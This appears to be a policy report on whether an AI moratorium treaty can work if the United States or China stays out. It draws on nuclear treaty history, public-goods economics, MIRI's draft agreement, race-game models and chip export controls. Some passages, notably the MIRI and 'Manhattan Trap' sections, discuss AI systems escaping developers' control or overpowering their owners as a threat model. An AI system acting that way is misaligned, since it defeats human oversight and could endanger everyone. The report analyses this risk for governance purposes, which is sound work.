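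An American briefing paper from around December 1992, nine months after China joined the treaty, still mentioned China's "continuing activities" with Pakistan's weapons programme. In 1995 a Chinese firm sold Pakistan ring magnets for enriching uranium. China pledged in May 1996 not to assist nuclear plants that were closed to inspectors, and President Clinton gave the certification the following year. By 2022 China's disarmament ambassador was calling the NPT the cornerstone of the whole non-proliferation system (Li, 2022, *Statement by H.E. Amb. LI Song on Nuclear Non-Proliferation*).

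China eventually dropped its hostility to the treaty, but that took more than twenty years, the end of the Cold War and the offer of something China wanted. Members of an AI treaty could hardly count on having that long. They would also struggle to offer a frontier power anything comparable, unless it needed their chips, equipment or markets.

### The test ban and the explosions that followed it

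China and France also stayed out of the Partial Test Ban and have never joined it. India and Israel, which refused the NPT, ratified the test ban within months. They gave up little by doing so, because the ban still allowed a state to build a bomb and test it underground, as India did in 1974.

The test ban was meant to stop radioactive fallout as well as slow the arms race. Its effect on fallout can be measured, and the absence of China and France mattered much less than it might have. The counts below come from *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, a table on the Atomic Archive website, and the final years come from Johnston's Archive's *Chronological Listing of Above Ground Nuclear Detonations*.

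| Country | Atmospheric tests | Total yield (megatons) | Last atmospheric test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 219 | 247 | 1962 |
| United States | 215 | 141 | 1962 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 8 | 1958 |
| France | 50 | 10 | 1974 |
| China | 23 | 21.9 | 1980 |

*Les grands enjeux pour la France de l'arrêt des essais nucléaires* (2026), from France's atomic energy commission (CEA), places four of the French atmospheric tests in the Algerian Sahara in 1960 and 1961 and the other 46 in Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. The Polynesian tests and China's 23 make 69 atmospheric tests after the treaty, compared with 455 by its three sponsors before it. The difference in explosive power is larger, at roughly 32 megatons against 396. A single Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons, in October 1961, released more energy than all the French and Chinese atmospheric tests combined.

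Fallout declined accordingly. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from it peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the natural background, and fell to about 0.005 by the end of the century. The decline in the average did not help people in French Polynesia, where France tested, and in 2010 France set up a compensation scheme for people made ill by its tests.

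The treaty does not deserve all the credit for ending American and Soviet atmospheric tests, since both countries had already stopped them at the end of 1962. But they had stopped before and then resumed. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions* notes a voluntary halt by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from November 1958 to September 1961. France carried out four small tests in the Sahara during that halt. These could not undo its environmental benefit, but they gave the Soviet Union an excuse to end it, and Moscow cited them among its reasons for resuming. After 1963, with a treaty in force, neither superpower used the much larger number of French and Chinese tests as an excuse to resume testing in the atmosphere.

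Pressure from outside the treaty also helped to end French tests in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. France then announced that it would move its tests underground, and in December 1974 the court held that these public statements were legally binding. France thus accepted the treaty's main rule without joining the treaty. China faced no such case and went on testing in the atmosphere for six more years.

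### What made the absences tolerable

Part of the explanation is that China and France had small arsenals. The Nuclear Weapons Databook Project put France's at almost 500 deployable warheads in the late 1980s, and China's was probably smaller. By Cabanel's figures, the United States had 11,714 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had 10,741 before the cuts agreed in 1991. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so an AI treaty without it would be more like the NPT without both superpowers. China has far less compute, but its capabilities are not correspondingly small, since its best released models trail American ones by only months.

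Deterrence also made French and Chinese weapons less alarming. A government that used a nuclear weapon could expect nuclear retaliation, so treaty members could tolerate an outsider's arsenal for decades. The threat of retaliation might also discourage a government from attacking others with AI. It would not prevent an accident or stop a system from escaping its developers' control, because the government responsible would not have chosen the outcome.

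The damage from atmospheric testing also grew with the number and size of the tests, so each test the sponsors gave up reduced it, whatever China did. Some harms from AI add up similarly. If half the world's developers stopped releasing models that help criminals break into computer networks, there would probably be fewer break-ins, though criminals would switch to the remaining models where they could. Supporters of a moratorium mainly fear a different kind of harm, that someone will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. If they are right, one such system could be enough to cause a disaster, and the training runs that other countries gave up would only have delayed it.

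The last condition was the NPT's aim, which was mainly to stop more states from getting the bomb, and China and France already had it. An AI treaty could likewise aim to keep the most capable systems from spreading beyond the countries that now build them. Countries outside the treaty would then threaten it mainly as suppliers, as China did with Pakistan. But supplying a nuclear programme takes shipments, engineers and years of work, while an AI company can put a model's files online for anyone to copy, as many Chinese developers already do. A treaty meant to halt frontier development itself would not meet this condition at all, because the countries that already have the technology are the ones that would have to stop.

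### Guarantors that kept their weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union could uphold the NPT for decades because it required little of them. They promised not to give nuclear weapons away, which they had little wish to do, and to negotiate on disarmament. The world's stock of warheads rose from about 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Every additional nuclear state would have reduced the two powers' advantage, so they protected that advantage both by enforcing the treaty and by keeping their own weapons.

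An AI moratorium would separate these interests. The United States and China would be its most useful guarantors because they have the most leverage over other countries and over the companies that would have to obey, but they would also give up the most. American politicians who object that a halt would let China win the AI race are objecting to a sacrifice that the NPT never required of their predecessors.

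Drafters could remove the objection by copying the NPT. The United States and China would go on training frontier models and promise not to pass them to anyone else. Other members would stay below a fixed amount of compute, open their data centres to inspectors and get access to American and Chinese models in return. Both powers might then join the treaty and enforce it. The treaty would keep companies from moving a forbidden training run to a third country, and it could matter more as chips spread and training gets cheaper. For now, though, it would mostly prohibit something hardly anyone outside the two countries is doing.

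Even an exemption might not bring in both the United States and China. The NPT offered one to China and France in 1968, and they refused it for more than two decades because they disliked the bargain and the countries that had drafted it. Washington or Beijing might react the same way to a text drafted by European governments. If Washington and Beijing instead drafted the rules for everyone else, other countries could complain that the powerful were forbidding others what they allowed themselves. India would be an obvious country to object, since it has never accepted the NPT's division of the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not.

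The Partial Test Ban offers a compromise between exempting the leaders and stopping them. Its sponsors gave up atmospheric testing, but they had already learned a great deal from 455 atmospheric tests and could continue underground. By the Acronym Institute's count, they carried out 1,335 underground tests, most of them after the treaty. An AI equivalent might let the United States and China keep training frontier models, but only in secured data centres and with safety tests before release. This could reduce thefts and accidents, as the test ban reduced fallout. It would do much less to slow development. China and France both exploded their first hydrogen bombs within five years of the test ban taking effect in October 1963.

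## How much harm one outsider can do

The Partial Test Ban Treaty could reduce fallout without China and France because total fallout is the sum of what each country's tests produce. Not every harm adds up this way, so how much one country's absence would weaken an AI treaty depends on the harm the treaty is meant to prevent.

Economists study this as a problem of global public goods, such as a stable climate. Every country benefits from a stable climate, including those that did nothing to protect it, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce what the others get. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. How much damage this does depends on how the countries' efforts combine.

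### How efforts combine

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), gives a chapter each to aggregate efforts, weakest links, single best efforts and mutual restraint.

The result of an aggregate effort depends on the total of what all countries do. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the usual example, since a tonne saved in Brazil helps as much as a tonne saved in Poland. The absence of a country that would contribute little hardly matters. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the outcome.

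The success of a weakest-link effort depends on whichever country does least. While smallpox survived in one country, all the others had to keep vaccinating against it, so a single country could have prevented all the savings from eradication. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett cites estimates that eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease, and then saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

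A single best effort needs only one capable country. American researchers developed both polio vaccines, with money from an American charity and mainly for American patients, and the rest of the world has used them ever since.

Under mutual restraint, each state gives up something it would like to do, on condition that the others give it up too. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union each had military reasons to keep testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but both preferred that neither did.

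Mutual restraint overlaps with the other categories because it is defined by what states have to do rather than by how their efforts combine. Barrett's chapter uses the ozone layer to illustrate both an aggregate effort and mutual restraint, because emissions of the chemicals that destroy it add up and each country would prefer a ban that exempted itself. Restraint can also be a weakest-link problem, if one state's lapse is enough to cause the harm. Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about whether one lapse would be enough in the case of AI.

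### Sorting the aims of an AI treaty

The table applies Barrett's test to six possible aims and assumes that one frontier power, either the United States or China, stays out.

| Aim | What it depends on | Effect of one absent frontier power |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing superintelligence | Weakest link, among states able to build it | Defeats it, after some delay |
| Limiting misuse | Mostly aggregate effort | Weakens it, but may defeat it for the worst misuse |
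| Restraining military AI | Mutual restraint | Defeats it between the two powers, weakens it elsewhere |
| Sharing incident reports | Mostly aggregate effort | Weakens it |
| Spreading benefits | Single best effort | Weakens it |
| Protecting members from imported systems | Each member's own effort | Weakens it slightly |

Preventing superintelligence is a weakest-link problem because one successful project is enough to build it. If such a project could cause a disaster, prevention depends on the least restrained state with the means to run one, which would probably be a strong state.

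The last country to stop training frontier AI would have different incentives from the last country to eliminate smallpox. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating too. The last country training frontier AI would have the market and any military advantage to itself. It would stop willingly only if its government believed that the project endangered its own people. A government that believed this would mainly want reassurance that others had stopped, but one that thought the danger was exaggerated would see their restraint as an opportunity. A treaty that aimed only to slow AI development would be less fragile, because each member's restraint would help to slow it.

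The harm from most misuse accumulates across many separate incidents, as the example of computer break-ins in the previous section suggested. China's absence would hurt efforts to limit misuse more than its place behind the United States in AI implies, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Biological weapons may be an exception to this cumulative pattern. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, since a pathogen released in one country threatens all of them. If a model could give a small group decisive help in making such a pathogen, a single unrestricted model would be enough to put every country at risk.

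If either the United States or China stayed outside the treaty, the other would find it hard to keep limiting its own military AI while its rival faced no limits. Smaller rivals could still gain from limiting each other's weapons. But rivalries are linked, and because India is also a rival of China, it would be unlikely to accept limits alongside Pakistan in a treaty that did not bind China.

Absences do less harm to the sharing of incident reports, though an American absence would do the most, because most frontier models are American. The missing report could still be the important one. Barrett recalls that Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret while the disease spread. They broke no international rule, because the health regulations of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a summary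 of a paper he wrote with Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville observes that collective action is easier where individual and group interests mostly align. Governments' interests probably do align over incident reports. Companies are a harder case, because a developer that reports a failure also tells its customers about it.

One willing supplier can spread the benefits of AI, so either frontier power could do much of this without the other. But the supplier can also refuse. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use the term "club good" for something many can share but its owner can withhold. Access to a company's model fits that definition. Safety research could also need only a single best effort, if whoever finds a reliable method publishes it. But according to Blomquist and colleagues, some safety work also makes models more capable, which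 gives a government a reason to keep it secret.

Protecting members from imported systems requires the least cooperation. A country can test a foreign product and refuse it whether or not the producer's government has signed anything, and that country gets most of the benefit. If a frontier power stayed out, members would mainly lose information, such as a developer's own test records. Import checks would miss downloaded models, which never pass through customs.

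### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how much a treaty can reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe when one power stays outside it. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that each year the United States has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, China has a 2% chance, and all other countries together have a 0.5% chance. Suppose also that these chances are independent and that any country that joins the treaty reduces its own chance to zero.

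The world avoids a catastrophe in a given year only if all three avoid causing one. The probability of that is 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995, or about 93.6%, so the annual risk without a treaty is about 6.4%. The annual risks in the other cases are calculated the same way, and the last column shows the risk of at least one catastrophe over ten years if the annual risk stays the same.

| Who stays outside | Annual risk | Risk over ten years |
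|---|---|---|
| Everyone (no treaty) | 6.4% | 48% |
| The United States and China | 5.9% | 46% |
| Only the United States | 4% | 34% |
| Only China | 2% | 18% |
| Only the other countries | 0.5% | 5% |

If every country except the United States and China stopped, the annual risk would fall by less than half a percentage point. If the United States also stopped, leaving only China outside the treaty, the risk would fall by more than two thirds. That is a large gain for a treaty without a pivotal country, but the total risk can never fall below the risk from the outsider alone, however many other countries join.

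The risk also accumulates. At these rates, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not in the 11th year without a treaty, in the 17th with only the United States outside, and in the 35th with only China outside. A treaty can therefore lower the risk each year and still fail to prevent a catastrophe in the long run. Its value would depend largely on how people used the extra years, for instance whether they learned to control more capable systems.

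It is doubtful that the American and Chinese risks are independent. Laboratories in the two countries build similar systems by similar methods, so if those methods are dangerous in one country, they are probably dangerous in the other. In the extreme case, ignoring other countries, China would cause a catastrophe only in years when the United States would cause one anyway, and the joint risk would be 4%. If China alone stopped, the risk would still be 4%, while if the United States alone stopped, it would fall to 2%. The more closely the two countries' risks are linked, the less it helps if only the less dangerous country holds back.

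### Leakage

So far the model has held China's figure at 2% whatever the United States does. In practice, a treaty that restricts an activity among its members may cause more of it elsewhere, an effect called leakage. Barrett describes how countries that cut their emissions raise costs for their own industry, which shifts production to countries that have not and increases emissions there. *From Contract to Status*, a comment on work by the legal scholar Nico Krisch, argues that leakage makes climate change, normally an aggregate effort problem, somewhat like a weakest link problem.

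If American companies had to freeze their models, some AI development could move to China. Customers might switch to Chinese models, and their payments would finance more training. Some researchers and investors would follow. So the annual risk with only China outside the treaty might be higher than 2%.

It would have to be a good deal higher before American restraint stopped reducing the total. If both countries carry on, their combined risk is 5.92%, which is 4% plus 2% minus the 0.08% chance that both would cause a catastrophe in the same year. If the United States stops, what remains is China's figure alone. American restraint therefore helps until that figure reaches 5.92%, almost three times where it started. At 4%, half the risk that the United States gave up has reappeared in China, but the world is still safer than if both had carried on. At 7%, it would have been safer for the United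 States to continue. (The break-even point is the same whether or not the other countries also stop, because their 0.5% affects both sides of the comparison equally.)

China's restraint would be easier to offset. If China stopped and the United States carried on, a rise of about half in the American figure, from 4% to 5.92%, would cancel the benefit. But China has far less compute, so less activity could leak.

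Whether China's risk could triple is a matter of judgement. China has too few chips to absorb most American development quickly. If America halted, Chinese developers would also have no new American models to distil, and a less frantic race might make both governments more careful. These effects could even reduce China's risk to below 2%.

But China's figure might also be low because China is behind. Its laboratories mostly build systems that American ones have already built, so they have had time to see what went wrong. If the United States stopped, Chinese laboratories would eventually overtake it and be the first to reach each new level of capability. Their annual risk could then approach the American 4%, or exceed it if they were less cautious, even if no engineers or customers moved to China. An American halt would therefore look less beneficial as China caught up.

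### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty for the most demanding aim in the table. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They argue that developers are not on track to keep such a system under control, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Many AI researchers put the chance lower or expect developers to manage the problem as they go. The case for such a strict treaty depends heavily on which side is right.

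The draft would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need permission and have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit would rule out training some existing models again. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using models that already exist.

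To enforce these limits, members would have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small cluster that inspectors missed would not be much use for forbidden training.

That protection would weaken if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the same sixteen chips could train an equally capable model in under two months. Progress can also come in jumps, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training methods and AI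 chips, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea.

The United States and China would run the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* describes an Executive Council that would decide unanimously and have only these two members at first, perhaps permanently. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 states that decided mostly by majority vote. The later draft gives other countries much less say and makes it clearer that the treaty could not work without American and Chinese consent.

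A member could leave with 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year it would have to help dismantle its own capacity to build superintelligence, though a government determined to race might expel the inspectors instead.

### MIRI's answer on countries outside

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has also written a post replying to the objection that a halt would fail if some countries refused to join. The team accepts much of the objection, conceding that one reckless project outside the halt could undo everyone else's caution and that a partial halt slows the most responsible developers first.

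An outsider could also do harm without coming close to building superintelligence. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful of researchers who moved there could make a large difference. A member might secretly place forbidden research on the outsider's territory. Companies there would have no compliance costs and could undercut companies in member countries, and those companies would then lobby their own governments against membership. If the outsider's scientists kept improving algorithms, a dangerous project would need steadily fewer chips. Members would have to spend money monitoring even a harmless outsider, and small countries would find this hardest to afford.

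MIRI mainly proposes denying outsiders chips and the equipment to make them. The chips outsiders already had would wear out and become obsolete. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement so that their own companies weren't undercut. They would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, equip or otherwise assist prohibited research anywhere, so a researcher who emigrated to continue it would risk arrest. Former AI developers would get paid positions in safer fields, which would make them more expensive to recruit. Countries that joined would have access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help.

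If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, use military force against its facilities. The treaty would not bind the outsider, so members would have to justify any attack under the general law on the use of force. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran to show how countries have dealt with dangerous weapons programmes. But North Korea got the bomb despite sanctions, a failure that the NPT survived. A note in the earlier draft treaty mentions the nuclear weapons of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and compares the danger from one outsider's superintelligence to that from a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, MIRI's treaty could not survive even one such failure.

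The remedies are still fairly convincing against a country with few chips and no frontier developers. Such a country would have to obtain thousands of chips from a supply chain that runs through a few states and companies, hire scarce researchers who would be risking prosecution, and hide the result from both US and Chinese intelligence. It might manage one of these, but probably not all of them for years. Better algorithms would make the task easier over time, so the remedies work only together with the restrictions on research.

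The same remedies would be much weaker if the missing country were the United States. Members could not easily deny chips to the country that designs and owns most of them. Banning American AI services would cut members off from the best models, and Barrett's chapter explains that threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would also hurt the states making them. Rules against assisting would affect few of the people whose help matters, because so many of them already work for American companies. Using force against a nuclear-armed superpower would risk the kind of disaster the treaty was meant to prevent.

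China is more vulnerable to a chip shortage, but it too has a large stock of chips, its own chip designers, nuclear weapons, and models only months behind the best. MIRI acknowledges that China is trying to reproduce each step of the chip supply chain. The post's claim that outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make the most advanced chips is about outsiders to a coalition that includes China, the United States and their close allies.

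When MIRI writes that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", it is referring to minor countries staying out. The post says that the United States and China "would necessarily be key players", and it relies on their trade and technology to attract or pressure everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but the halt was not enforced elsewhere, they estimate that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

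## If only one of the two joins

MIRI's plan has the United States and China halting together. If only one joined a treaty, it would have to hold back while its main rival carried on, and it would do so only as long as its government preferred that to racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when a government would prefer to hold back.

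### When a state would rather pause than race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence. Each chooses once whether to race or to pause, which here means developing slowly and carefully. If a state that raced builds superintelligence first, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both states. A state that paused has no risk of losing control of its own system, but its precautions make it less likely to be first. Even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, so the results do not apply directly to a permanent ban.

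Four quantities determine which choice is better. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start in computing power, research and economic size. The winner's advantage, W, measures how bad it is to come second. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control, C, is in the same units, so a C of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Technical uncertainty, σ, determines how much a head start matters. When σ is small, even a slight lead makes victory almost certain.

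An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

- Both states pause, because each fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win.
- Both race, because each is more afraid of losing. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both pause if they trust each other to, and otherwise both race.
- The leader pauses and the follower races. The leader will probably win anyway and can afford to be careful, while the follower's best chance is to cut corners.

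The paper's appendix derives the lowest C at which each state would pause. In the formulas below, s is the chance (0.85) that a racing winner keeps control. P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost from racing against a state that has paused. The last two columns give the thresholds for W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Decision | Lowest C at which the state pauses | Level (Δ = 0) | Clear leader (Δ = 0.2) |
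|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × (1 − P) − 1 | 1.59 | Below 0 |
| Leader, if the follower races | sW/(1 − s) × (eᴮ − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 | 8.86 | 1.35 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × P − 1 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| Follower, if the leader races | sW/(1 − s) × (eᴮ − 1) × P − 1 | 8.86 | 16.4 |

In the case with a clear leader, the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced. If C is 2 and the follower races, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing, so it pauses. If the leader pauses, the follower can expect 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races. Both would race if C were below 1.35, and both would pause if it were above 3.56.

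Between those values, the leader would be willing to join a treaty without the follower. By the same formulas, the risk of catastrophe is 15% if both race. If only the leader pauses, the follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, but the overall risk falls to 5.7%, because a catastrophe then requires the follower to win. If only the follower pauses, the leader wins 97% of the time and the risk is still 14.6%. The follower's restraint reduced the risk more under the invented yearly risks in the previous section, because there each country remained dangerous year after year, while in this model only the first to finish can cause a catastrophe.

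The leader can pause alone without falling behind only because its lead is large. Racing is worth 0.15 on the scale of Δ, so a leader ahead by less than that would become the underdog if it paused alone. When the two states are level and C is between 1.59 and 8.86, the outcome depends on trust. Each state would have to be about 79% sure that the other would pause before doing so itself if C were 2, but only 20% sure if C were 5.

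All of this depends on assumed numbers. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on expert surveys, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. Nobody has measured W or C. The model also doesn't convert Δ into months or chips, so we can't use it to determine whether the American lead is closer to 0.2 or 0.05.

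The model also has only two players, and neither can choose a middle option, such as continuing under stricter safety rules. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make pausing less attractive, and that the middle option would sometimes be best. They treat each country as a single decision-maker, although American companies also race one another.

They assume, too, that both governments see the same C. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is a fair description of a W of 1 and leaves C out altogether. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the cost seriously, citing Biden's 2023 executive order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. Those examples all predate the American refusals of 2025 and 2026. (Two of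 the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

### The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for restraint without estimating how much harm losing control would do. Supporters of an American race already believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

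One danger is that a race would lead to war. A decisive advantage would have to include a way to defeat another country's nuclear deterrent, so China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip plants before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could race without provoking an attack only if China did not understand what was at stake, could not tell how close the project was, or expected to win. But if China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. The project's progress would be hard to hide because it would need such large data centres. And China would expect to win only if the race were very close, in which case neither side could spare time for safety.

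Another danger is that a country could lose control of its own AI system. A system that could overpower every rival's army could also overpower its owner's army. For the advantage to be decisive, the system would have to improve faster than rivals could copy it, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it against their own government, so an American victory might not protect American democracy.

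Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing, so a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. That threshold is very low, but the payoffs are invented, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the threshold rises from 20% to 79% when the parameter C falls from 5 to 2.

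The argument works best against people who accept both of its premises. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, there is less reason to race, but also less reason to expect a preventive attack. A government might also push ahead for economic reasons or to keep a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman accept is different from racing to superintelligence. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but this looks doubtful now that the companies with the most capable models sell them to the public.

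One of their examples shows why a government might still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will build. The choice would reverse if something cut China's chance below 10%. For an American government thinking of halting alone, the obvious candidate is a restriction on chips.

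### The United States in, China out

American developers lead Chinese ones by about four to nine months. If the Americans stopped and the Chinese continued at their present speed, China would catch up in that time. If a shortage of chips and the lack of new American models to distil halved China's speed, the halt could last eight to 18 months before the United States had to decide whether to let China overtake it.

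A government determined never to fall behind would also have to allow for the notice period for withdrawal. If it had a seven-month lead and the treaty required four months' notice, as Finke recommends, it would have to give notice three months into the halt. Four months is already short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, so the same government would have to give notice five months before the halt began.

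A slowdown would use up the American lead more slowly than a halt would. If American developers worked at half their former speed and Chinese developers kept theirs, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. A cap on computing power alone might have roughly this effect, because developers could still improve their models with better data and algorithms, as Finke notes. MIRI's draft also limits research, which makes it safer if everyone joins, but the United States would lose its lead sooner under those limits if China stayed out.

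Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and with other countries. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States might keep its lead even if it is cautious, and rushing could start a race with China. However, China's intentions are hard to verify. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is not government policy, but an American president would find it hard to dismiss.

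### What chip controls can do

The United States can try to keep its lead during a halt by restricting the chips that China can buy or rent, as it already does. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and began to judge applications case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions. The chips must have a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales must not delay American orders, and a seller may ship at most half as many units of a product to China as it ships to customers in the United States.

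That last limit is relative, so the more H200s American customers buy, the more can go to China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to 100,000, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

In the end, Beijing held up the trade. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports. Their combined computing power is nearly equal to the estimated total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then announced in November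 that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

China evidently wants to depend less on American technology, even if this leaves its companies short of computing power for now. That weakens the threat of a chip ban, since Beijing is already turning down chips it could have. But the shortage also limits what Chinese developers can train in the short run, when an American halt would need Chinese progress to be slower.

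The United States tightened its controls again with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the older rules on physical exports did not prevent. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, a seller now needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

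"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, roughly equal to 760 H100s. At half their maximum speed, that many chips could complete the largest training run that MIRI's draft would allow, 10²⁴ operations, in about a month. The threshold would therefore be too high to enforce a treaty as strict as MIRI's, though it does rule out renting the much larger clusters that frontier training needs.

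The same rule formally repealed most of a Biden-era regulation, including its controls on model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Chip controls don't cover weights. If American developers halted, the best model anyone could download would probably be Chinese, and within months it might match the best American models. People in member countries could then run it on their own machines.

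Enforcement has also been slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Megaspeed also supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The new rule on remote access came two years after the investigation began. If a halt depended on a lead of several months, officials would have to close such gaps much faster.

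American officials have not always wanted to close it. The head of the bureau that grants export licences pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Lobbying would probably get stronger during a halt, because chipmakers would lose their largest American orders and China would be the obvious place to replace them.

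The controls have still left China with a serious chip shortage, which its own factories are unlikely to end soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit the ways it could expand. Chinese chips are nevertheless taking a growing share of the home market. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips there, 86% more than a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% to 678,000. These figures come from the research firm IDC, as repeated in *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem. They overstate Huawei's position, because its chips are individually less powerful than Nvidia's best.

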